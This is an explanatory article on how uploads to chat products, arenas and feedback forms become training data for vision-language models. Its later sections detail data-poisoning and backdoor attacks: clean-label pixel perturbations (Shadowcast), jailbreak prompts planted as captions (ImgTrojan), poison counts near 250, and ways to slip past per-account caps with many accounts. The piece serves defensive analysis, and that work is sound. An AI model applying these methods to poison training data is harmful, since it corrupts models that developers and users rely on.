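# User-uploaded images and conversation logs as training data for vision-language models

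## How an uploaded image becomes a training example

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read documents, explain diagrams and solve homework problems from a picture. Developers train them on large numbers of examples, and some developers include photographs and screenshots that people upload to chat products and model-comparison sites or attach to feedback. OpenAI, for example, may use the prompts, replies, images and files of individual ChatGPT users to improve its models, depending on each user's settings. An uploader is anyone who submits an image, whether or not they made it or appear in it.

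### The three parts of the model

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. In the common patch-based design, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a list of numbers called a vector. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so that each one carries information about its own square and the whole scene. Vo calls the results visual tokens, by analogy with the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model processes. The connecting mechanism converts the visual tokens into the numerical format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and produces its answer one token at a time.

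These parts can differ enormously in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connecting layer of 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to join an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion. They trained only the connecting layer, which held less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, the finished model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, so training a tiny fraction of a model can substantially change what it does.

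### Visual instruction tuning

Visual instruction tuning is the step that teaches the connected model to answer requests about pictures. Each training example holds an image, an instruction and the reply that the model should give. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced the method with a model called LLaVA. During training, the model receives the image and the instruction and computes a probability for each successive token of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these:

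p(reply | image, instruction) = p(x₁ | image, instruction) × p(x₂ | image, instruction, x₁) × …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the reply's tokens. The loss is minus the logarithm of this product, and training adjusts the parameters to make it smaller. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.05 adds about 3, so the parts of a reply that the model did not expect account for most of the loss.

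Liu and colleagues computed the loss only on the reply's tokens and the marker that ends the reply, as did Lee and colleagues in 2026. The model therefore learns to give this reply when it receives a similar picture and question, but it isn't trained to produce the picture or question. Someone who controls the reply controls what the model learns to answer, and changing the image or question affects when it gives that answer.

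Liu and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and updated the connecting layer and the language model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, treats this practice as common. When a model is trained this way, an uploaded image can change the connecting layer and the language model but not the encoder.

### One electricity bill

Suppose a woman photographs her electricity bill, uploads the picture to a chat product and asks how much she owes and by when. The model answers £61.50, last quarter's payment, which is printed higher up the page. The right answer is £84.20, due on 14 March. She notices the mistake but closes the app without correcting it. Her settings allow the company to train on her conversations. Her record would change as follows in a hypothetical but typical pipeline.

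| Stage | Image | Question and reply | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Phone photo, 4,032 × 3,024 pixels, lying on its side | Her question; the reply "£61.50" | Account, time, language, model name, training setting; no rating |
| Selection | Same photo | Same text | New: permission to train, category "document" |
| Filtering | Upright, 2,048 × 1,536 pixels; black boxes over name, address and customer number | Same text | Internal code in place of the account; image checksum; quality scores |
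| Pairing | Same as after filtering | Her question; a new reply, "£84.20, due on 14 March" | New: who or what wrote the reply |
| Training | 12,288 patches of 16 × 16 pixels | Question tokens without loss; reply tokens with loss | None reach the model |

The first row is a conversation log, the stored record of a user's images and messages, the model's replies and any rating. Real logs contain more than this. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects the prompts, photos and files people give its Gemini assistant, the replies, any feedback, and details of the device and its general location.

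During selection, the developer first checks whether it is allowed to train on the conversation, then decides whether to choose it from the many that are eligible.

The chat companies describe filtering in a sentence or two. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* mentions tools and automated processes that filter or obfuscate sensitive data. OpenAI makes a similar promise in *How your data is used to improve model performance* to reduce the personal information in training data. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller account, although they were cleaning more than 200 public datasets and no private uploads. Their programs discard files that will not open, turn photographs upright, limit the longest side to 2,048 pixels, and remove stray characters and turns with empty answers. Another program flags near-duplicate images. Models then score every question-and-answer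 turn from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, how far the answer depends on the image, and how well the question and image correspond. None of these four scores measures whether the answer is true. The reply "£61.50" could score well on all four even if it were wrong, because it is tidy, on topic and impossible to give without the picture.

The mistake can therefore only be removed at pairing. The developer can train on the logged reply, which the user received, or on a regenerated reply, which a person or a model writes later for training. Google's reviewers suggest better responses to some of the chats they assess, and the company uses the suggestions to improve its models. A developer could also replace the question, keeping the woman's photograph but none of her conversation. Lee and colleagues took images from 13 public sources and had another model, Kimi-K3, write both the questions and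 the answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a growing use of synthetic prompts and other machine-made training material.

The finished example has a standard format. Wiedmann and colleagues use a list of images, a list of alternating user and assistant turns, and metadata such as the original source and the quality ratings. The metadata is not stored in the model, so the trained parameters carry no label that leads back to the electricity bill. The developer's records are the only direct link between the model and the bill. For every example, Lee and colleagues kept the source, the licence and the image's checksum, a short code computed from the file that lets a developer find the same file later.

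### Three channels and what each one stores

The bill came from a chat product. It could also have come from an arena, a public site where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, or from a feedback form, which is often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button next to a reply.

| | Chat product | Arena | Feedback form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Yes, with other files | Yes | Any image in the conversation that goes with the feedback |
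| Prompt | Yes | Yes, one prompt for both models | Yes, usually with the whole conversation |
| Reply | One per prompt | Two per prompt, with both models' names | The rated reply and the others around it |
| Vote | None | A choice between two replies | A verdict on one reply |
| Account | Usually a signed-in account | Optional; IP address and device data in any case | Present at first; some companies remove the link before use |

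Arena, the company that runs the best-known arena, says in its *Privacy Policy* that it collects prompts, images and votes, along with metadata on how, when, where and by whom each item was submitted. It may pass this content to the developers of the models on the site, who may use it to improve their products, so an upload can reach a company where the uploader has no account. LMSYS (2023), the research group that started the site as Chatbot Arena, released an early text-only set of such records, each with two model names, both conversations, the vote and an anonymised user number. *VisionArenaHomework*, an image dataset from geoskyr on the sharing site Hugging Face, has fields for the images, the conversation, the model, the language, the user number and the time, and a flag for preset images. Votes are used in a separate kind of training, in which the model learns from the choice between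 two replies.

Rating a reply can share much more than the rating itself. When a ChatGPT user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, under which the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years when a user gives a thumbs rating. Google can collect the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads. Developers who build on OpenAI's models also have a feedback button, which is off by default. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes it as sharing the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. If the woman had opted out of training and then pressed thumbs-down on "£61.50", her photograph could still have become training data.

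Anyone who audits such a pipeline needs to look at the account field. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects chats from the account before outside reviewers see them. Both steps protect the user, but they also remove the field that would show that four hundred bills came from one person. A developer who wants to limit each account's share of the data therefore has to apply the limit earlier or keep an internal code, as in the example above.

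### From a fixed collection to the public

The first instruction sets did not use images that users had uploaded to a model. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-Instruct from COCO, a public collection, using photographs that already had captions and boxes marking where the objects were. They gave the captions and box coordinates to a text-only version of GPT-4, which wrote questions and answers without receiving the images. This produced 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. Human annotators wrote only a few seed examples of each type.

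That procedure could produce wrong answers, since GPT-4 had only the captions and boxes to work from. But the image collection was complete before the project began, so nobody could add a photograph to it to influence LLaVA. Each picture also came with an independent description that a person or program could check the reply against. The electricity bill has no such description. The only accounts of its contents are the uploader's message and the model's reply, which in this case is wrong.

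The gap is harder to close by hand in larger datasets. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) draws on about 22 million instruction examples from its predecessor and another 24 million from FineVision, which together are nearly three hundred times the size of LLaVA-Instruct. FineVision alone holds 17 million images. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 47,000 hours to view them all. Wiedmann and colleagues had reviewers audit random samples instead.

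Developers accept uploads because they make good training data. In *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), a model fine-tuned on conversations from an arena that required no registration scored 17 points higher on the MMMU benchmark than the same base model trained on LLaVA-Instruct. However, the developer has to vet uploads before training on them, by checking who a contributor is or whether a contribution is sound. Downloaded datasets need vetting too. The backdoor attack on vision-language models in *CBV* (2026) starts when someone publishes a doctored dataset in a public repository and waits for developers to use it. Anyone who can reach an upload form can submit images, even after learning what the developer does with them.

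### Poisoned examples, backdoors and clean-label poison

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has added or altered to change what the trained model does. For example, a group of friends might upload hundreds of photographs of tomatoes and tell the model each time that the fruit is a "moonfruit". The model uses the name in its replies, the developer trains on those replies, and the next version calls tomatoes moonfruit. The misread electricity bill could also teach a model something false, but it is an ordinary error because nobody put it there for that purpose.

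Poisoning attacks a model through its training and affects people who never meet the attacker, unlike the better-known attack of showing a doctored picture to a finished model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists poisoning as one of four families of attack, and only 11 of the 65 works in its main comparison fall into that family.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might answer questions about photographs normally but reply in rhyme whenever a small green star appears in the corner. Its test scores would look normal because ordinary test images have no green star. The attacker in *CBV* wants the model to behave normally on clean inputs and give a reply of the attacker's choosing on triggered ones. *BackdoorVLM* covers several behaviours more harmful than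 rhyming, including refusing to answer and substituting one concept for another, with poisoned examples making up at most 5% of the training data. In a set the size of LLaVA-Instruct, 5% would be 7,900 examples.

A reviewer would reject the tomato photographs at a glance because the word does not fit the picture. A clean-label poison, by contrast, is a poisoned example whose image and text look correctly matched to a person. For example, a reviewer would approve a photograph of a teapot with the text "a teapot", even if the pixels also carried a pattern too faint to notice. After training on enough of these examples, the model might call a mug a teapot whenever the mug's photograph carries the same pattern. This is possible because the language model receives only the encoder's vectors, and small changes to the pixels can shift those vectors. Jain and colleagues describe how such misleading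 vectors pass from the encoder into the stage that combines image and text.

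## Two published datasets made from user uploads

The moonfruit photographs and the altered teapots would have to pass any checks the developer runs before they could be used for training, and the chat companies describe those checks only in outline. Academic groups have published much more. The fullest account accompanies VisionArena, a dataset of 230,000 conversations about images that Chou and colleagues released in December 2024 from the logs of Chatbot Arena. A smaller dataset, WildVision, came from a similar site the same year. The LLaVA project also trained on images and questions from its public demo, but only a short description of that collection is available.

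### How VisionArena collected its chats

Chatbot Arena started with text, and LMSYS (2024) announced image support in June 2024. It counted 17,429 votes on image conversations in about two weeks, in more than 60 languages. The VisionArena dataset covers February to September 2024. Chatbot Arena was free, with sponsorship from companies that run models, and required no registration. Visitors only had to accept terms of use that allowed the operators to store and release their conversations.

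Visitors could vote in the usual arena comparison, which the site called a battle, or chat directly with a model of their choice. Either way, a conversation could contain only one image. The published dataset includes 30,000 battles. Its larger part, VisionArena-Chat, has 200,000 conversations in 138 languages between 72,933 users and 45 models.

That is an average of fewer than three chats per user, which doesn't show whether any one person dominates the data. Chou and colleagues also don't explain how they told users apart on a site without accounts. If they relied on IP addresses, one person with a phone and a laptop could count as two users, and a whole school could count as one. A per-account cap, which limits how many examples from one account may enter the training set, would be no more reliable than this count of users.

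Some of the images came from a "random image" button instead of visitors' uploads. The button offered pictures from five existing datasets of *New Yorker* cartoons, charts, scanned documents, photographs containing text, and paintings. These preset images appear in about 15% of VisionArena-Chat, or roughly 30,000 conversations, though visitors still wrote their own questions. Chou and colleagues left the preset images out of the battles because they wanted the natural mix of what people upload.

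Most of the questions required the model to read text in the image, and many were homework problems or questions about diagrams. Chou and colleagues suspect that people used direct chat to get free help with daily tasks from models that normally cost money. They think most users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in technical fields. The dataset has few medical images, maps or requests from people who need help seeing.

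### The checks, in order

The uploads went through three stages of checking:

1. Before the visitor received a reply, the site ran one detector for sexual images and another for child sexual abuse material, for which Chou and colleagues cite Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. The site tagged and ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent content.
2. The site ran OpenAI's text moderation tool on the prompts in all battles. In direct chats it did this only for proprietary models, to comply with their owners' usage policies. It didn't moderate prompts to open models, and Chou and colleagues note that this leaves the data open to later analysis.
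3. Before publishing the dataset, the researchers used Google's Vision API to find personal information in the images and text, and removed content with human faces or identifying details.

Chou and colleagues warn that these automated detectors can make mistakes and that the dataset may still contain sexual content or personal information. They ask anyone who finds such material to report it so they can remove it.

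The order of these stages matters for privacy. The electricity bill in the earlier example would have passed the first two because it is neither indecent nor abusive. Google's tool should have detected the name and address, but the researchers used it only when they prepared the dataset for release. By then, the company whose model answered the question would already have received the whole photograph.

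Anyone who trains on all of VisionArena-Chat will include prompts that were sent to open models and never screened by a moderation tool. None of the three stages was meant to find poisoned examples, such as a photograph of a tomato with the word "moonfruit", which contains no nudity, abuse or personal details.

### WildVision and its repeated images

*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arena with more than 20 models, where visitors could also give a reason for their vote. The site collected 8,076 votes in 102 days, and its logs held more than 20,000 chats. The public release later grew to 45,170 chats and 10,383 battles, according to Chou and colleagues' comparison.

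The two datasets differ most in how often images recur. WildVision-Chat has about 33 different images for every 100 conversations, compared with 62 in VisionArena-Chat. When Chou and colleagues grouped the English conversations by topic, some of WildVision's largest groups covered unusually specific topics, such as detailed descriptions of a cartoon dog, diseases of rice leaves, and the assembly of shock absorbers. These groups contained many duplicate prompts. The repetition probably has a harmless explanation, perhaps that people were testing ideas for applications on a free site. Still, repeated submissions made up a noticeable share of a public dataset without anyone needing to plan it, and a developer who sampled at random would have trained on many duplicates.

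Lu and colleagues also turned some of the uploads into a test, WildVision-Bench. They ran a detector for sexual content on the images, removed duplicates and chose 500 varied examples. GPT-4o scores a model by comparing its answers with those of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose score is set at 50. The resulting ranking closely matches the arena's ranking from human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the same order). Chou and colleagues later used this test to measure the effect of training a model on VisionArena.

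### What training on the chats achieved

Chou and colleagues trained two copies of Meta's base model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, one on 100,000 conversations from VisionArena-Chat and the other on 100,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct. For both, they froze the vision encoder and trained the connecting layer and the language model for three passes through the data. They also listed the scores Meta had reported for its own instruction-tuned version, which was trained on more than 3 million examples.

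| Test | VisionArena (100,000) | LLaVA-Instruct (100,000) | Meta's version (over 3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision-Bench | 56.9 | 10.4 | 47.2 |
| MMMU, college-level questions | 43.0 | 27.9 | 50.7 |
| MMMU-Pro, a harder version | 27 | 12 | 28 |
| HallusionBench, errors such as seeing things that aren't there | 45.2 | 38.7 | 48.6 |
| MME, perception | 1,437.0 | 1,067.6 | 1,421.7 |
| MME, reasoning | 345.4 | 262.1 | 327.5 |

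The gain on MMMU is 17 points according to the abstract, but 15.1 points when calculated from the two scores in the results table. The 15.1 figure is safer to use. The gain on WildVision-Bench is 46.5 points.

Results like these make user data very attractive. The model trained on arena chats beat the one trained on LLaVA-Instruct on every test. It also beat Meta's version on WildVision-Bench and both parts of MME, with about a thirtieth of the data. Meta's version did better on the other three tests. Nobody had to invent the questions or commission the pictures. Operators of popular chat products collect such material every day as a by-product, and it resembles what their next models will have to handle.

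It is much less clear how much of the gain came from the uploads themselves, because the two training sets differed in their images, questions and replies. Chou and colleagues took the VisionArena replies from 16 of the strongest models on the site, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models could process images, whereas the GPT-4 that wrote LLaVA-Instruct could not, so some of the improvement probably came from training on better replies. To separate the effects, a developer could have one strong model write new replies for both sets and then train on each. If the gap shrank to a few points, the developer could get most of the benefit from public images and avoid the risks of uploads.

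The choice of test may also have raised VisionArena's score on WildVision-Bench, which consists of arena prompts and so resembles VisionArena's conversations far more than LLaVA-Instruct's. The judge is GPT-4o, several versions of which wrote training replies, so it may have favoured a familiar style. MMMU is less open to this problem because it has fixed correct answers. However, most of its questions are multiple choice, so the LLaVA-Instruct model's 27.9% is not far above guessing, and the 15-point gap partly reflects how poorly LLaVA-Instruct prepares a model for exam questions.

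Chou and colleagues checked whether the arena chats contained questions from the tests. They converted each question into a vector and counted any pair with a similarity of at least 0.8 as a match. They found 47 matches for MMMU (0.4% of its questions), 23 for MMMU-Pro (1.3%) and none for MME or HallusionBench. That is too few to explain the results. But they compared only the questions, not the images, so the check could miss a test image uploaded with a differently worded question. They also left out WildVision-Bench, which showed the largest gain and whose 500 examples came from a public arena much like their own.

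Chou and colleagues selected the best models to get high-quality replies, but this also happened to exclude most of the unscreened text. Of the 16 models, 14 were proprietary, so the site had moderated most of the prompts in the training set. A developer who selected conversations by topic or language would not get this protection.

### LLaVA-NeXT's demo data

LLaVA-NeXT, released in January 2024 as a successor to the original LLaVA, used a set of 15,000 examples made from user uploads. According to the launch announcement (LLaVA, 2024), the images and instructions came from people who had tried the project's online demo. The team filtered out examples that raised privacy concerns or might be harmful, then had GPT-4V, a stronger model that accepts images, write the replies. The announcement doesn't say how the filtering worked or how many examples it removed.

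The team wanted requests as varied as those the finished model would receive, and replies good enough to please users. Demo visitors could provide the requests but not the replies. Having GPT-4V answer the logged requests gives uploaders less influence than training on the demo's replies would, because the demo's false answers never enter the training set. Uploaders still choose the images and questions that GPT-4V responds to.

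The 15,000 examples made up about 2% of the 760,000 used in the final stage of training. In that stage the team updated the full model, including the vision encoder, so the demo images could affect how the model converts every later picture into vectors. The effect would probably be small because the demo images were such a small share of the data.

The benefit of these examples is impossible to isolate, because the team also raised the image resolution and added other data, including documents and charts. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 36.2 on MMMU, against 36.4 for the previous LLaVA of the same size. On LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), an open-ended test that Liu and colleagues had built from 24 varied images and 60 questions, the score rose from 72.5 to 87.3. The team hoped the demo data would improve conversation, but GPT-4V's replies from other sources and the sharper images could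 have produced the same pattern.

LLaVA's developers promised to make its code, data and model public. Ten months later, in November 2024, *FocusLLaVA* (2024), a paper on reducing the computation such models need, reported that the real user data had not been released. Its researchers used 200,000 examples from another dataset instead. Withholding the user data protects the people who uploaded it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the filtering, looking for poisoned examples or repeating the training. VisionArena's chats are public, so anyone can inspect them and find any personal details the detectors missed.

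### What developers have disclosed since

The most useful recent disclosures about commercial models come from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must state in the official template whether they trained on data from users' interactions with any of their products, and what types of data were involved. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any summaries in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

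Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public assessment by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, has now found 80 summaries, including some from all three companies. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company trained on data from people's use of its other products, such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. It lists images among the types of data covered. The summary also applies to later releases of the same model. An auditor would need to read the whole document to learn that the training images may include user uploads, because this appears only in the section on user data. An entry several pages earlier describes the images as coming from public sources, partnerships and synthetic generation, and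 doesn't mention users.

The summary gives a total of more than a billion images, the highest range on the form, but not how many came from users. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. The summary doesn't describe how the company selects conversations, any limit on how much one user can contribute, or any check for poisoned examples. The most recent training data of any kind dates from 6 August 2026, and the model went on sale in the EU on 3 September. If that data included uploads, OpenAI had at most four weeks to vet them, train on them and test the result. AIAL graded the summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

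## What an unvetted uploader can and cannot do

How strict the checks on uploads need to be depends on how much harm an uploader can do. An uploader chooses the picture and writes the question, but does not write the reply, pick the training examples or train the model. In most laboratory attacks on vision-language models, the attacker also writes the reply, so the success rates, often above 80%, are probably higher than an uploader could achieve.

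### Uploaders and paid annotators

Developers have long paid annotators to label images and write replies. Annotators usually work for a contractor that knows their names and bank details. They sign a contract, read instructions and practise before their work counts. Many contractors also mix in test questions with known answers and drop annotators who often get them wrong. Annotators who submit false work can lose their pay and jobs.

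Uploaders go through almost no vetting. A chat product may have only an email address or phone number for them, and an arena may have only an IP address. Uploaders agree only to the terms of use. Nobody trains them, and since they come for answers, they may not think of themselves as contributors. Test questions use pictures the developer chose and knows the answers for, so they don't suit uploaders, who bring their own pictures. The usual penalty for abuse is a closed account, and opening a new one takes a few minutes.

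Annotators can be a threat even when they are under contract. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers could infiltrate the external contractors who supply training data, although few researchers have studied how practical this is. A corrupt annotator would also have more power than an uploader, because annotators often write the replies that the model learns from, while an uploader has to get the model to write something false.

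### Attackers, careless users and innocent carriers

A deliberate attacker uploads images to change the next model. The friends who renamed tomatoes "moonfruit" are a harmless example, but a company might use the same method to make a model praise its products. Attackers can read the developer's published policies, try different images and adjust their approach after each new release.

A careless user has no such aim, but might upload the same chart forty times while testing an app, press thumbs-down by accident, or insist that a rash is harmless because they hope it is. These uploads can teach a model errors, but the errors usually vary, unlike an attacker's, which all push the model the same way. Careless uploads become more of a problem when they resemble each other, as WildVision's duplicates did.

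A user can unknowingly upload an image that an attacker altered. For example, a student might save a diagram from a website and ask a chat product to explain it. The developer then has no attacker account to close, and a per-account cap does little because copies of the image arrive from unconnected people with ordinary histories. However, the attacker no longer controls the question asked about the image and can't know who will upload it, or where.

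Some people may alter their own pictures to protect themselves. *DP^2-VL* (2026) proposes data poisoning as a way to protect private photo collections from vision-language models. If someone treated their holiday photos this way and later asked a chat product about one, they would submit a poisoned image without meaning to mislead anyone.

The developer's response should depend on whether the uploader is a deliberate attacker. If so, the developer should remove everything from that account and look for related accounts. If the uploader is innocent, the developer should look for other copies of the image instead. Closing the student's account would punish the wrong person and leave the other copies in the data.

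### One person with many accounts

A free account often needs only an email address, so one person can create dozens. Some services also ask for a phone number, which raises the cost but doesn't stop a determined attacker, who can rent numbers. An attacker can connect through different networks so that the accounts don't share an IP address, and can use each account normally for a few weeks before the attack. They can also recruit volunteers, whose accounts really belong to different people.

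Using many accounts weakens any per-account limit. With a cap of ten examples per account, 25 accounts can still supply 250. The cap makes the attack slower and more expensive, though, and the developer can look for the group of accounts, which may upload similar images, use similar wording or be active at the same times.

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users marking messages as "spam" or "not spam", and spammers have tried to skew it by reporting huge quantities of spam as legitimate mail. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, described advanced groups of spammers doing this and counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

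The Gmail case shows that people will attack a training signal on a large scale when they stand to gain from it. But it resembles votes more than uploaded images, because each report gave the filter a label directly, whereas an uploaded photograph comes with a reply that the uploader didn't write. Spammers also had an obvious reward, since more of their messages would reach inboxes. Someone who poisons a chat model may wait months for the next version before learning whether the attack worked.

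### What each channel lets an uploader control

| | Chat product | Arena | Feedback form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | Yes | Only in images already in the conversation |
| Prompt | Yes | Yes, the same prompt for both models | Already written; some forms accept a comment |
| Vote | No | Yes, between two replies | Yes, for or against one reply |
| Reply text | Only by steering the model | Only by steering two unknown models | Only by steering, unless the developer trains on written corrections |
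| Selection for training | Can often refuse, but can't insist | Can't insist | Can sometimes make a conversation eligible, but can't insist |
| Training method | No | No | No |

An uploader does not fully control even the pixels, because a service may shrink or compress an image before storing it. An attacker's biggest obstacle is controlling the reply, because replies are what the model learns to produce.

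An uploader can steer the reply through the prompt, most simply by asking the model to repeat a sentence or copy out the text in a picture. This gives the uploader almost complete control over the words, but the resulting example mostly teaches the model to repeat text on request, which it can already do. A later user who uploads a similar picture and asks an ordinary question probably won't see the planted sentence.

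A conversation with several turns could do more damage. Suppose the friends first tell the model that tomatoes are called moonfruit, then upload a photograph of a tomato and ask what it shows, and the model answers "moonfruit". Training on the whole conversation teaches the model to use a name that the user has just supplied, which is reasonable behaviour. But if the developer splits the conversation and keeps only the second turn, the training example pairs the photograph and a neutral question with a false answer. The friends wanted to submit such an example but could not do so themselves.

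Programs that shorten or split conversations should therefore discard any turn that depends on an earlier one. Regenerating the reply would also help, because a competent model given only the photograph and the neutral question would answer "tomato".

### Shadowcast: a picture that the encoder misreads

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known clean-label attack on visual instruction tuning. In one experiment, the researchers tried to make a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Each poisoned example paired a photograph of Biden with a caption naming him. The researchers changed each colour value in the photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, but enough to move the encoder's vectors close to those for a photograph of Trump. During training, the model therefore learned to connect Trump-like vectors with Biden's name.

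The clean training set contained 3,500 images with detailed descriptions. Xu and colleagues added between 5 and 200 poisoned examples and trained the model LLaVA-1.5 for one pass through the data, leaving its encoder unchanged. They tested it on 200 new, unaltered photographs of Trump. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with 30 poisoned examples and more than 95% of the time with 50. A second attack, which made the model mistake a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light, succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 examples. Scores on two general tests of visual question answering hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both attacks.

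The attack has no trigger, so a user who uploads any clear photograph of Trump can get the wrong name. Xu and colleagues also trained models to describe junk food as nutritious and video games as good for physical health. The video-game result is less striking because a model trained only on clean data already gave that answer for about half of the test images.

The attack required little computing power, since altering each image took about 86 seconds on one graphics card and 50 would take a little over an hour. It also required access to the encoder, which is realistic for open models but not for most commercial ones. The attack was weaker when the researchers prepared the images with a different model, but it generally still worked. It survived JPEG compression in three of the four tasks, so ordinary image processing does not reliably remove the threat.

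An uploader might not be able to obtain the caption the attack needs. If they upload the altered photograph of Biden to a chat product and ask who it shows, and the product uses an encoder like the one the attacker fooled, the model will probably answer "Donald Trump". That answer fits the image's vectors, though not the visible picture, so training on it would reinforce the correct link between Trump-like vectors and Trump's name and undo the attack.

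The uploader could name Biden in the question so that the model repeats the name. But a model already gives a high probability to a name that appears in the question, so repeating it adds little to the loss and would probably have a weak training effect.

A regenerated reply could be more dangerous. If the developer has a different model write it, and the altered pixels don't fool that model's encoder, the new reply will correctly name Biden, and the developer will have accidentally completed the poisoned pair. Regeneration stops the moonfruit attack because the new model correctly identifies the tomato, but similar accuracy could help Shadowcast. Xu and colleagues supplied the captions themselves and did not test any of these routes.

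### ImgTrojan: ordinary pictures with hostile captions

*ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong et al., 2024) left the images unchanged and replaced their captions with jailbreak prompts, which are texts that try to get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. After training on these pairs, the model tended to recite the jailbreak prompt when an attacker showed it one of the images and asked for a description. It was then more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn.

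The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 9,198 images with captions. They tried two jailbreak prompts and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer. After training without any poison, the rate was 8.8%.

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Harmful answers, role-play prompt | Harmful answers, fictional-character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
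| 5 | 0.05% | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| 92 | 1% | 83.5% | 28.1% |

Each share in this table is the number of poisoned images divided by 9,198. Tao and colleagues list 92 images as 0.01% in their dataset sizes, which is too low by a factor of 100.

A single poisoned image was enough with only one of the two texts. The attack also depended on asking for the description first. With 92 poisoned images and the more effective text, harmful answers fell from 83.5% to 20.3% when the researchers asked the harmful question directly. The trigger was the exact image from training, so the single-image result mainly shows that a model can memorise one unusual caption.

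After the model trained on another 10,000 clean examples, the stronger text's success rate fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, but the weaker text's rose from 28.1% to 39.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that later training on clean data will remove the behaviour.

The attack in ImgTrojan would be hard to carry out through ordinary uploads. It puts the hostile text in the reply of a training example, where an uploader can't write. An uploader could ask the model to repeat the text, but that request would then appear in the prompt, and a later user who only asked for a description wouldn't have made it. The attack would be much easier for a corrupt annotator or for someone who publishes a dataset. A feedback form that accepts corrected answers could also make it possible, if the developer trained on those answers without checking them.

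### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Souly and colleagues found that, in text-only language models, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe poison mainly as a percentage, which suggested that large datasets were safer, since 1% of a million examples is far more than one person could easily submit.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of data per parameter, so larger models received more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

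The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a developer does with conversation logs. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same for GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

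These experiments are good evidence against relying on a large dataset for protection, but weaker evidence that 250 uploads would poison a vision-language model. That number comes from testing one simple behaviour, and others may need more or fewer examples. The attacker also wrote everything that the model learned from, including the harmful answers in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the realistic training that follows.

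Shadowcast doesn't show whether poisoning with images depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the dataset, because Xu and colleagues used only one size of clean dataset. Their 50 poisoned examples made up 1.4% of the total. In a dataset as large as LLaVA-Instruct, an attacker would need about 50 if the number matters, but about 2,260 if the percentage does. A developer could find out by repeating the experiment with the same poisoned images and progressively more clean data. Until then, the cautious choice is to assume that about 50 are enough.

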